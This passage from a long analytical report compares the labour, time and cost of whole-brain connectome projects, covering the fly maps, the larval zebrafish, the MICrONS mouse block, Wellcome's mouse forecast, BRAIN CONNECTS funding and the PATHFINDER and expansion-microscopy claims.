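| Version | October 2024 | October 2025 preprint; the 2026 version has 11,710 cell types |
| **Clock** | | |
| Start | Images published 2018; proofreading from 2019 | Project 2008; specimen probably July 2020 |
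| End | October 2024 | Data October 2025; journal September 2026 |
| Main span | At least 6 years | About 5 years |
| Waiting | Unknown | Nearly a decade for microscopes, before this specimen |
| **Cost** | | |
| Equipment | Unknown | Seven customised microscopes, price unknown |
| Imaging | 21 million images; microscope-years unknown | 7.6 microscope-years |
| Computing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Paid proofreading | 33 person-years, including any volunteers | 44 person-years |
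| Volunteer proofreading | Unknown share of the 33 | None reported |
| Donated engineering | Unknown; Google and Amazon gave support | Unknown; Google did the segmentation |
| Development | Unknown | 2008 onwards, cost unknown |
| First-of-a-kind cost | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marginal cost | At least $5 million | At least $6.6 million |

Most of the costs are unknown because the public accounts name funders without giving totals. FlyWire lists the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Wellcome Trust, Britain's Medical Research Council, the US National Science Foundation, a Princeton institute, a US intelligence research agency, Google and Amazon. It also gives several NIH grant numbers. Anyone can look up the size of those grants, but their sum would leave out the other funders' money and might include research that had little to do with the map. For the male map, MRC LMB names the Howard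 Hughes Medical Institute, Wellcome, the Medical Research Council and two sources of fellowships and scholarships.

The $19 million that The Transmitter reports is for a new effort to give more laboratories access to the technology. It is not the cost of the female map, although the article is about Bock and mentions his 21 million images.

### The female brain and nerve cord

A team from Harvard Medical School and Princeton published a map of a female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Nature* on 8 June 2026. Harvard supplied the images. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* puts the fly's nervous system at around 160,000 neurons and says the FlyWire team joined the work after finishing its own map.

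Both this female map and the male one have been announced as firsts. The male map was the first to have corrected data, but the female map was published in a journal three months before the male map was. When the male data came out in October 2025, the female map was already public, but Berg and colleagues described it as a work in progress, with the nerve cord further along than the brain. Januszewski and Jain now call the female map complete.

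Press reports also seem to refer to different maps of the whole female brain. The New Indian Express says that the male map followed a complete female one "earlier this year", which looks like a mistake if the newspaper meant FlyWire's 2024 map but makes sense if it meant the June 2026 map. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* compares the male with the 2024 brain. A record that lists only "the female fly connectome" could therefore be misdated by nearly two years.

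No comparable labour figure is available for the new female map, so it can't yet help show whether proofreading is getting faster. It should be the best test of the three, because many of the same people had just finished proofreading another brain map.

### Whether the second map took less labour

Proofreading labour per neuron rose slightly between FlyWire and the male map, from 28 to 32 minutes. Per cubic millimetre of tissue, both took a little over 800 person-years, though the fly brain's volume is a rounded figure.

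Experience may still help. The projects overlapped, so the male map wasn't a second attempt by people who had finished the first, and different teams counted hours in different ways. The comparison is cleaner within Janelia, where labour fell from about four hours per neuron on the hemibrain to 32 minutes on the male, although the hemibrain's neurons were larger on average.

Janelia's savings came from several sources. Most of its proofreaders had worked on earlier maps, while new ones needed at least six weeks of training. Google's tracing had improved, and Januszewski and Jain report further gains since then from a newer system, PATHFINDER. Earlier maps also helped the team sort neurons into types. When it reached the male's left optic lobe, a visual area of the brain, it could compare each cell with those in the right lobe, which it had already sorted. Berg and colleagues say this greatly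 sped up the work.

Teams can use some of the labour that better software saves to make the map more complete, so labour per neuron can understate the improvement. The team that mapped the male fly tried to trace every loose fragment with at least 100 synaptic connections, and went down to 50 in the central brain and the right optic lobe. For smaller fragments, it used AutoProof, a program trained on the proofreaders' earlier decisions, which attached about 200,000 fragments without a person checking each one, at an estimated error rate of about 3%. Berg and colleagues estimate that this was equivalent to four person-years of work, but it raised the share of complete connections by only about 1.3%.

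Proofreaders left 84.6 million fragments unattached, most with very few synapses. Berg and colleagues assume one person can link 200 a day. At that rate, linking them all by hand would take about 1,700 person-years, nearly 40 times the 44 person-years the project took. Those 44 person-years produced a map that is 40% complete by connections, so forecasters should state what level of completeness they assume for a larger brain.

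### What else a second map shows

With only one connectome, researchers can't tell whether a feature is typical of the species or peculiar to one animal. For example, FlyWire's female fly has one cell of a particular visual type in each optic lobe, but when Janelia finished the male's right lobe, the cell was missing. This could have been a sex difference, but the team later found the cell in the left lobe, so the right lobe had probably developed wrongly. Berg and colleagues estimate that such errors affect fewer than 1% of neurons on each side.

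Comparing the maps revealed real differences between the sexes. The preprint lists 7,205 cell types that look the same in both, 114 that differ in shape or number, 262 found only in males and 69 found only in females. The cell type definitions are also becoming more stable. Researchers had to revise more than 44% of the cell types when they matched the hemibrain to FlyWire, but matching FlyWire to the male changed the labels of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. The first percentage counts types and the second counts neurons, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a third fly would need few new types.

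Researchers would still need to map many more flies to measure normal variation, and proofreading each one currently costs at least $5 million. Mice will pose the same problem on a larger scale. Because Schons expects the first human emulations to pool data from many brains, the cost of each additional connectome may affect lead time as much as the cost of the first.

### The larval zebrafish

The larval zebrafish would be the first vertebrate with a whole-brain connectome. It has roughly 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, so it adds little evidence about scale. It is useful because the larva is transparent, which lets researchers record the activity of nearly all its neurons under a microscope while it is alive, then preserve and map the same brain. Neither the fly maps nor the 1986 worm map comes with activity recordings from the same animal.

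The finished larval zebrafish connectome hasn't appeared. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that several whole brains had been imaged and segmented and proofreading was under way, and they expected the connectome in 2026. On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

They describe two datasets, which a forecaster should score separately. One, made with Harvard, combines the structure of a whole larval brain with the molecular types of its cells, and the paper on it had not yet been published. The other, Fish Fire&Wire, is more important for emulation because it pairs whole-brain activity with the structure of the same larva. Google has released a preliminary version of it.

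Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the worm. For 100,000 neurons, that is about $10 million, which is consistent with the usual figure of over $10 million spent since 2019 on a brain that researchers both recorded and imaged. This is only weak confirmation, because one number may have been derived from the other.

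The $100 figure is also provisional, because it dates from before the proofreading was finished. If a zebrafish neuron takes half an hour to correct, as a fly neuron does, proofreading the whole brain would take 25 person-years and cost about $3.75 million. The final cost could be noticeably higher, depending on how much of that the estimate already includes. If the total includes the recordings, it covers work that the worm and fly figures leave out, so the cost of mapping alone has fallen further than the drop from $16,500 suggests.

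## Plans and budgets for a whole mouse brain connectome

The furthest published step toward a mouse connectome is a map of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain's volume. The MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) programme published it in ten papers in April 2025. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, the papers represent more than seven years of work by more than 150 scientists. NIH and IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded the work.

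Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that the team first recorded the activity of neurons in a chosen cubic millimetre while the mouse watched videos of landscapes, then cut that tissue into 28,000 slices for imaging.

In 1979 the molecular biologist Francis Crick said it would be impossible to get an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) presents MICrONS as an answer to him. MICrONS doesn't yet meet his description, because people have corrected only a small share of the wiring.

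| Entry | MICrONS |
|---|---|
| **Completeness** | |
| Neurons included | About 120,000, or 0.17% of the mouse's 70 million |
| Neurons proofread | Just over 1,700 axons by January 2025, about 1.4% |
| Synapses attached | 523 million detected; share with a known neuron on both sides unknown |
| Individuals | One mouse, with activity recordings from the same region |
| Extent | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
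| **Clock** | |
| End | Papers April 2025; proofreading still under way |
| Main span | More than 7 years |
| **Cost** | |
| First-of-a-kind cost | About $100 million, with no public breakdown |
| Marginal cost | Unknown |

The $100 million figure is for the whole programme and comes from GeekWire, a technology news site. It works out to about $830 for each neuron in the block, and most of the neurons' reconstructions still contain mistakes made by the software. The figure presumably includes the activity recordings and years of work on methods, so the map alone cost less.

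Multiplying the cost and duration of MICrONS by 500 gives $50 billion and 3,500 years. Both figures are unrealistic because no one would build the equipment 500 times or map the blocks one after another. Zimmer writes, more cautiously, that a whole mouse brain would take "decades or centuries" with current methods.

### The Wellcome forecast

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, published the most detailed forecast for a whole mouse brain. Its summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, gives the proofreading labour and a target date. Schons quotes most of the other figures. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne 2024), written for the non-profit E11 Bio, adds the cost of registration (aligning the images) and segmentation. The last column below is calculated from their numbers.

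| Line | Forecast | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million; 20 electron microscopes for about five years | 100 microscope-years; $10–15 million per microscope |
| Image data | About 500 petabytes (500,000 terabytes) | One byte per voxel at 10 nanometres |
| Registration and segmentation | $400 million a year for two years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion; about 100,000 person-years; 7–15 years | 6,700–14,300 people working full time |
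| Whole project | Up to 17 years | $8–22 billion |

The imaging budget depends on microscopes that can each cover five cubic millimetres a year, which means recording about 160 million voxels a second without a pause for five years. The microscopes that imaged the male fly would take 700 times as long. Newer machines are much faster because they scan with many beams at once. Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* describes two with 91 beams each, one for Harvard and one for Princeton. Imaging at that speed would still be about eight times too slow. Coarser images can make up some of the difference, since mouse neurons are thicker than fly neurons, and the rest has to come from less downtime.

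The data line matches the exabyte given earlier for a mouse brain, which assumed two bytes a voxel. Payne, citing the Wellcome report, puts the cost of keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. None of the three cost lines seems to include this. A project could avoid most of this cost by compressing the images as they arrive, as Payne proposes, but nobody could then check a doubtful trace against the originals.

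On these numbers, proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total. Payne says more than 95%, which fits only the top of that range. His chart also lists proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14–30 billion, but the figure printed beside it is $7–21 billion.

The phases also overlap. Five years of imaging, two of segmentation and 15 of proofreading add up to 22 years, so a 17-year project would have to start proofreading within two years of the first image. This is feasible if the team processes each region as soon as it has been imaged and the segmentation software already works well.

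Wellcome's summary also contains a second forecast. It says a whole mouse connectome "should be a goal on a 10-15 year timeline", or between 2033 and 2038, and that the project must cut manual proofreading below the 100,000 person-years it might take with the technology of the day. The 17-year forecast is for a project without better tools, while the 10-15 year timeline depends on someone developing them. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites the Wellcome forecast as about 15 years and $10 billion, which lies within the range of the separate lines.

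In March 2021 John Ngai, who directs NIH's BRAIN Initiative, a neuroscience funding programme, told the Simons Foundation that it would be at least five years before technology let scientists start building a map of the whole mouse brain. He thought that building it with the technology of 2021 would take "a decade or two". The five years ended in March 2026, and the American projects are still aiming at pieces of 10 cubic millimetres. This is consistent with his forecast, since he gave five years only as a minimum.

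### What "proofread" must mean

A hundred thousand person-years is 200 million hours, or about 2.9 hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons gives 40 hours or more per mouse neuron, at least 14 times as much. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey that cites the same Wellcome report, gives 300,000 to one million person-years rather than 100,000. Schons also estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000. The table converts these figures to the same units, using Schons's rate of $150,000 per person-year.

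| Basis | Hours per neuron | Person-years for a mouse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly neuron in FlyWire | 0.5 | 16,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Wellcome's summary | 2.9 | 100,000 | $15 billion |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 9–29 | 300,000–1 million | $45–150 billion |
| Schons, $1,000 a neuron | 13 | 470,000 | $70 billion |
| Schons, 40 hours a neuron | 40 | 1.4 million | $210 billion |

Differences in wages explain some of the disagreement. If a mouse neuron takes 40 hours and costs $1,000, the proofreader costs $25 an hour, a third of the rate used here. Wellcome's $7–21 billion would pay for 100,000 person-years at $70,000 to $210,000 each, or 300,000 to one million at about $22,000 each. Wages at both levels exist somewhere in the world, so the dollar figure isn't enough to determine which labour estimate is right.

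The higher range may come from scaling up the fly by volume. Payne puts a mouse brain at about 6,500 times the size of a fly's, while *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) uses a smaller figure for the fly brain and gets a ratio of 28,571. Multiplying FlyWire's 33 person-years by these ratios gives 215,000 to 940,000 person-years. But scaling by volume probably overstates the labour, because fly tissue is harder to correct. It has about 25 times as many neurons per cubic millimetre, and their fibres are finer.

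Even after allowing for wages and scaling, the 2.9-hour and 40-hour figures can't be for the same job. The 40-hour figure fits Schons's strict definition of a reconstructed neuron, which requires a person to follow every branch of a long axon to its end.

Proofreaders could do much less in an average of 2.9 hours. They might join the cell body to its dendrites and the main branches of its axon, cut away anything that software has wrongly merged, and leave the small twigs unattached. The fly maps use roughly this standard, which left only 40% of the detected connections in the male fly's map complete. A mouse map of this kind would show most cells and their main targets but lack many of their connections.

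The other possibility is that only the large neurons take 40 hours and most of the brain's neurons take much less. If 6% took 40 hours and the rest took half an hour, as a fly neuron does, the average would be 2.9 hours. The mouse brain contains many small neurons, but no published figure gives the hours for large and small neurons separately.

Correcting a random sample of neurons from the MICrONS block could settle this with fairly little labor. Correcting 200 neurons, each to a stated standard, would take at most about four person-years. Correcting all 120,000 would take about 170 person-years at 2.9 hours each and 2,400 at 40 hours. The 1,700 axons already corrected are a poor substitute for a random sample unless the team chose them at random, because researchers tend to start with the cells that interest them.

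### BRAIN CONNECTS

The largest programme aimed at a whole mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS (BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales), which NIH launched in 2023 and planned to run for about ten years. Schons summarises its aims as scanning about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and building the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Even if everything goes to plan, the diagram itself will come after 2033.

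Two of its projects each aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of the brain. Jeff Lichtman at Harvard leads one, with partners including Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) announced Google's part. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, a public record of the grant, describes the method. The team scans a whole brain with X-rays to locate the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and navigation, and cuts the brain into thin sections. As with the male fly, an ion beam shaves the tissue between images, but each electron microscope has many beams. Undergraduates will help with proofreading. The grant runs from September 2023 to August 2028.

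The Allen Institute in Seattle leads the other project. Patsnap's *NIH BRAIN Initiative-funded research will lay the groundwork to map entire brains* describes its target as a 10-cubic-millimetre piece, also imaged with electron microscopes. In April 2025 a researcher told the Science Museum, for *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, that the team could already show a centimetre-wide section of a mouse hemisphere at MICrONS resolution. That is useful evidence about staining and imaging wide areas, but it doesn't test whether a team can collect tens of thousands of such sections in a row without losing any.

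Harvard's *Jeff Lichtman Awarded NIH BRAIN Initiative Grant to Map Entire Mouse Brain* reports a $30 million award. Despite the title, the grant covers only 10 cubic millimetres, which works out to $3 million per cubic millimetre. Wellcome's budget for imaging and segmentation is about $2.2 million per cubic millimetre, so the two budgets are roughly similar except for proofreading.

The Harvard grant can't cover proofreading at Wellcome's rate of 200 person-years per cubic millimetre. At that rate the Harvard block needs 2,000 person-years, or $300 million, which is ten times the whole grant. Unless software does nearly all of the correction, whatever the team publishes in 2028 will be another large block with only a small share proofread, like MICrONS.

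The Harvard work then lost its federal money. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had cancelled two BRAIN CONNECTS grants, among more than $3.2 billion in grants and contracts it terminated or froze at the university. Lichtman's grant was worth $3.3 million the previous year. Aravinthan Samuel's was worth $1.1 million, and Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works with Lichtman's team, describes it as more focused on speeding up image generation. Harvard and Princeton were building their microscopes at the time.

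Harvard offered to cover up to 80% of lost grants, but only until June 2026. The partners considered moving the grant to another institution. It's unclear whether NIH restored the money. FindATrial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps* lists the project as NIH-funded under a higher record number than the 2024 one, which suggests at least one more year of funding.

### Federal money in 2026 and 2027

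BRAIN CONNECTS depends on the budget of the wider BRAIN Initiative. That budget fell from a peak of $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Cummings (2026), in *BRAIN Initiative Surges 33% to $429M as Cures Act Funding Kicks In*, reports an increase to $429 million for fiscal 2026.

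That recovery is probably temporary. Of the $429 million, $195 million came from the 21st Century Cures Act, whose ten years of funding ended with fiscal 2026. Unless Congress replaces that money, the initiative has about $234 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million.

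Both sums are far below the Wellcome forecast. Even the forecast's cheapest version, spread over 17 years, costs about $470 million a year, more than the initiative's entire 2026 budget. A whole mouse connectome currently needs either a new funder or much cheaper proofreading. Schons thinks new methods could cut the total to $100 million.

The initiative's priorities have also changed. Its ten-year road map, published in November 2025, gives priority to database integration, therapies that target particular circuits, human neuroscience, and the overlap between neuroscience and AI. It lists BRAIN CONNECTS among the data collections to integrate. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard neurobiologist, told The Transmitter that if politics continued as it was going, he guessed the road map's goals would not be met in the United States within ten years.

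NIH is still inviting proposals for scalable mapping technologies through *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a reissued call with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 and no fixed limit on budgets. A separate call for studies of brain circuits opened on 31 August 2026 and gave applicants 38 days. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that the second call offers teams of three to six investigators around $1 million a year. That amount can pay for a study that uses connectomes, but an organisation planning to run 20 microscopes for five years needs a more predictable funder.

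Some experts are choosing smaller projects. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the FlyWire fly, told The Transmitter in October 2026 that he doesn't want to find another "Mount Everest" connectome to map. His $19 million effort will image smaller volumes for researchers who lack the equipment. This work is still useful for emulation, since Wellcome's report asks for many small mouse volumes, paired with activity recordings or molecular labels, to go with the complete one. But it won't make the complete map arrive much sooner.

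### Britain and E11 Bio

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, which mapped the worm and co-led the male fly project, also wants to map mouse brains. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) records an award to study how a fly's brain changes when it learns, the brains of more complex insects, the basic architecture of the vertebrate brain, and the mouse's subcortical areas (those beneath the cortex) that link sensation to movement. The laboratory asked for £15.2 million for equipment, mainly Britain's first multibeam electron microscope.

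The mouse goal covers only part of the brain. At the speed Wellcome assumed, one microscope would need a century to image all of it. Cambridge University Health Partners' *The Connectome for Beginners* argues for a larger British effort by comparing it with the Human Genome Project, which Britain invested in despite complaints that other countries would do the work anyway. Neither document gives a date for a mouse result. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* says that methods from the fly project will enable work on larger brains.

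E11 Bio has the most ambitious schedule of these projects. It gives each neuron a barcode, a combination of marker proteins that lets software recognise the same neuron in different places, and images the tissue with expansion microscopy. In December 2024 Payne set out a plan to increase the imaged volume and the variety of barcodes about tenfold every year, and to map an entire mouse brain within five years.

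The first date slipped. Payne promised a preprint on the method in early 2025, but it appeared on 1 October 2025, when *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot study in mouse hippocampus. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows a reconstruction of a sparse set of neurons across 10 million cubic micrometres (0.01 cubic millimetres), so most of the cells in that volume are missing.

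If that was the pilot's volume, a whole brain is 50,000 times larger. If the volume grew tenfold a year from October 2025, it would reach a whole brain in the middle of 2030, about half a year after the target. Meeting the December 2029 target would require the volume to grow about 13-fold a year, while also moving from a sparse set of neurons to all of them.

### Results to check before a whole brain

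The table lists results that an outsider can check. It omits Chinese projects and European ones outside Britain, one of which could reach these sizes first. In the rows marked "inferred", the date is calculated from the project's stated targets, not given by the project.

| Due | Result | Project |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 (inferred) | About 0.1 mm³ with barcodes | E11 Bio |
| Fiscal 2027 | Congress replaces the lost $195 million | BRAIN Initiative |
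| August 2027 (inferred) | Images of 10 mm³ of hippocampal formation | Harvard and Princeton |
| October 2027 (inferred) | About 1 mm³ with barcodes | E11 Bio |
| August 2028 | Reconstruction of the 10 mm³, with some proofreading | Harvard and partners |
| 2028 | Another 10 mm³ | Allen Institute |
| December 2029 | Whole mouse connectome | E11 Bio |
| 2033 | Infrastructure for a whole mouse brain | BRAIN CONNECTS |
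| 2033–2038 | Whole mouse connectome, with better tools | Wellcome's goal |
| 2040 | Whole mouse connectome, with 2023 technology | Wellcome's upper estimate |
| No date | MICrONS block fully proofread | MICrONS |
| No date | Mouse subcortical areas | LMB |

Any delay will show up first at E11 Bio, which has a volume due every autumn. If E11 Bio missed a deadline, we would learn little about electron microscopy, which the other projects use.

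For electron microscopy, the earliest good signal will be the release of images from the Harvard and Princeton block. Two microscopes at Wellcome's assumed speed would image 10 cubic millimetres in a year. If imaging isn't finished by about August 2027, the team will have less than a year for segmentation and proofreading before its grant ends. A delay may only reflect the cancelled funding, so it would help to know when the microscopes began running and whether each is imaging the five cubic millimetres a year that the forecast needs.

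Getting the images on time would not test the most expensive part of the forecast, which is correcting the neurons, just as it did not for MICrONS. The most informative number would be the hours needed to correct a mouse neuron, published with the share of its synapses that end up attached to a known partner. No project has promised to publish that number by any date.

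## Testing the claim that a mouse connectome could cost $100 million

Schons says that researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, roughly an eightieth of the cost in the cheapest version of the Wellcome forecast. That is $200,000 per cubic millimetre, a fifteenth of what NIH awarded Harvard for each cubic millimetre of its block. It is also $1.43 per neuron, enough to pay for just over a minute of a proofreader's time at $75 an hour.

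He bases his case on PATHFINDER, a Google Research program that joins the neuron fragments left by segmentation, and on E11 Bio's combination of expansion microscopy and barcodes.

Later in the same essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and each further one in the tens of millions, assuming that proofreading will be "basically automated". This fits his itemised budget of $180–340 million for a single connectome. Using the midpoints of that budget ($200 million for infrastructure and $60 million for each brain), the average cost per brain falls to $100 million once five have been mapped. The $100 million figure therefore makes sense as an average cost per brain in a programme that maps several, but it is too low for the first connectome, even by his own numbers.

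Reaching $100 million requires cutting the cost of proofreading and also cutting the combined cost of imaging, alignment and segmentation about tenfold. Even if proofreading were free, the Wellcome forecast would still include $1.0–1.1 billion for those other steps. PATHFINDER and barcodes are competing ways to reduce proofreading, while expansion microscopy mainly makes imaging cheaper.

### How PATHFINDER joins fragments

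Segmentation software works from a small neighbourhood around each point in the images, so it tends to make split and merge errors where an axon is thin or the image is blurred. A person fixes these by zooming out and checking whether the result looks like a neuron.

PATHFINDER automates part of that judgement. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, explains that the system divides the images into fragments, finds possible ways to assemble them into neurons, and evaluates whether each resulting shape is plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a separate model with a wider field of view does the evaluating. Schons says this model learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of neurons that people had already checked, and rejects joins that don't fit those patterns. The worm team checked its own tracing in a similar way.

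Januszewski and colleagues tested the program on every axon in a block of mouse cortex, which rules out selection bias. They report an error rate about a tenth that of the best earlier software, and proofreading up to 84 times faster than prior estimates for a whole mouse brain.

The 84-fold figure needs more caution than the tenfold one because it is a gain over earlier forecasts of labour, whereas the tenfold figure is a gain over other software. Some of the 84-fold gain may therefore come from better images or from a pessimistic forecast.

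The test block is also too small to measure how well the program traces long axons. The largest map of mouse tissue is the cubic millimetre that MICrONS published, so the PATHFINDER block holds at most 0.2% of the brain. Most long axons leave a block of that size well before they end. A program whose error rate looks small inside a block can still break most of the axons that cross the brain.

Image quality also matters, and these images came from a multi-beam electron microscope combined with ion-beam milling, the method the Harvard project plans to use. Zanichelli and colleagues call the result a step change in the economics of connectomics "if validated and generalized" to other datasets. Schons's price depends on achieving the same gain with images of expanded tissue, and nobody has yet published that result.

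### What the labour would cost

Schons gives the throughput as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. That is exactly 84 times 800, so the earlier estimate was probably 800 cubic micrometres an hour. He seems to be describing the program's speed, but the rate is relevant to the price only if the hours are hours of human work, and the 84-fold comparison suggests that they are.

The labour cost *C* follows from the volume *V*, the rate *r* and the hourly wage *w*:

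*C* = (*V* / *r*) × *w*

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres is 500 billion cubic micrometres. At 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, covering it would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. The table compares this with other rates.

| Cubic micrometres per hour | Source of the rate | Person-years | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Probable baseline for PATHFINDER | 312,500 | $6.3 billion | $47 billion |
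| 2,500 | Implied by Wellcome's 100,000 person-years | 100,000 | $2 billion | $15 billion |
| 4,000 | Five times the baseline | 62,500 | $1.3 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 67,200 | Schons, for PATHFINDER | 3,700 | $74 million | $560 million |
| 750,000 | Needed for a $50 million bill at $75 an hour | 330 | $7 million | $50 million |

The baseline of 800 agrees with the lower end of the range in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, 300,000 person-years. Wellcome's estimate is a third of that, 100,000 person-years, so PATHFINDER's gain over it is about 27-fold. Dividing Wellcome's estimate by 84 would mix the two baselines and give about 1,200 person-years, a third of the right answer.

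At $75 an hour, proofreading at PATHFINDER's rate costs $560 million. That is far less than Wellcome's $7–21 billion, but still more than five times Schons's $100 million price for the entire project. The project could meet that price only with much lower wages. Zanichelli and colleagues assume $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, which lowers the cost of proofreading to $74 million and leaves $26 million for everything else.

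The rate also implies only 6.4 minutes per neuron (7.4 million hours spread over 70 million neurons), about a fifth of the time a fly neuron takes now. The 40-hour figure for a mouse neuron refers to a cortical pyramidal cell, one of the hardest kinds to trace, and covers only the local part of its axon. An 84-fold gain would cut that time to 29 minutes. If every neuron took 29 minutes, the mouse would need about 17,000 person-years and $2.5 billion. For the average to be 6.4 minutes, most neurons must be much easier to trace than a pyramidal cell, which is plausible but unmeasured.

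The evidence for more modest gains is firmer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading certain pyramidal axons was five times more efficient in a newer 0.1 mm³ block of mouse hippocampus than in MICrONS. *Autoproof* (2025) reports a similar saving on the male fly, where the AutoProof program could deliver 90% of the joins in one proofreading task with 20% of the effort.

That result also means the last 10% of joins took four times as much effort as all the others. An 84-fold saving leaves 1.2% of the original labour, so achieving it depends heavily on how many difficult joins a team is willing to leave undone.

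Google released PATHFINDER in May 2025, but a year later *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) still called proofreading the rate-limiting step in connectomics. The paper was published with a dataset of more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders on split and merge errors in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data. Running PATHFINDER on a shared dataset like this would show whether its gain holds for other species and microscopes.

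A full-scale test would be cheap by the standards of the field. Correcting the whole MICrONS block at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour would take about 7.4 person-years and cost $1.1 million. Its images are of a different type, so a poor result would not rule out the claimed rate on better ones. Harvard's block of 10 cubic millimetres would be a fairer test because it uses similar microscopy and has Google as a partner. Correcting it would take about 74 person-years, or $11 million, compared with 2,000 person-years at Wellcome's rate. If the team publishes that block by August 2028 with nearly every neuron corrected, the labour estimate will have proved correct at a fiftieth of a mouse brain. If the published block has only a few thousand corrected neurons, the estimate will have failed.

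### Swelling the tissue

In expansion microscopy, a technician fixes a slice of brain, usually 50 to 70 micrometres thick, and forms a water-absorbing gel inside it that attaches to the proteins. Chemical treatment then loosens the tissue so that it swells evenly when the gel soaks up water. To expand the tissue further, the technician sets the swollen sample in a neutral gel, forms another swelling gel inside that, and adds water again. The procedure takes four or five days. Laboratories routinely expand brain tissue 4- to 16-fold in each direction, and newer methods reach 40-fold.

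In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) describe LICONN, an experiment that used repeated expansion to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex, at a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They stained all proteins at once, which shows cell outlines much as an electron micrograph does, and photographed the gel with a standard spinning-disk confocal microscope. Flood-filling networks, the software that Janelia and Google used on the male fly, then traced the neurons, and people corrected the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues judge the accuracy comparable to that of the best electron microscopy.

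The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, which is also LICONN's resolution in depth. Its voxels are smaller, at 9.7 by 9.7 by 25.9 nanometres, so a 50-nanometre axon is about five voxels across and two deep. That leaves little margin for distinguishing two axons of this size that run side by side.

LICONN also labels molecules in the same images. Markers for synaptic proteins distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and another marker shows gap junctions between astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells. Electron microscopy usually misses such junctions. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to predict the positions of some synaptic proteins from the cell outlines alone, which could let laboratories stain each gel fewer times.

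The LICONN team imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or 17 million voxels a second. A whole mouse brain is 500,000 times larger, so at the same speed it would take 3.25 million hours, or about 370 microscope-years, compared with 100 in the Wellcome forecast. The gap is smaller than the difference in equipment would suggest, partly because LICONN's voxels are larger than the 10-nanometre voxels that Wellcome assumed. Seventy-four ordinary confocal microscopes running without a break could image the brain in five years.

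If a project had only 20 microscopes, each would have to record about 65 million voxels a second, four times LICONN's rate, around the clock for five years. Light-sheet microscopes should reach this rate more easily than confocal ones because they illuminate a thin plane and photograph all of it at once. Payne expects light-sheet imaging of expanded tissue to match the throughput and resolution of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.

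Sustained imaging speed matters more than burst speed. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a multi-beam electron microscope can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts but averages only 100 to 200 million once sample changes and downtime are included. Light microscopes will also lose time to handling samples, which are bulky. A mouse brain expanded 20-fold in each direction, the factor Schons mentions, fills about four litres of gel.

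One large advantage of thick slices is that axons cross far fewer cuts. An axon that runs 10 millimetres crosses about 170 cuts between 60-micrometre slices, compared with 250,000 between the 40-nanometre sections used in serial electron microscopy. The tissue on either side of each cut still has to match up after the slices have swollen separately, and losing even 50 nanometres of tissue at a cut can hide the thinnest fibres.

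In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) chart an exponential rise in the efficiency of imaging brain anatomy. They note that many of the studies on the chart collected different types of data, some high-resolution electron micrographs and others images of expanded tissue with room for several molecular labels. Payne and Januszewski are co-authors, so the optimism comes partly from people building the tools.

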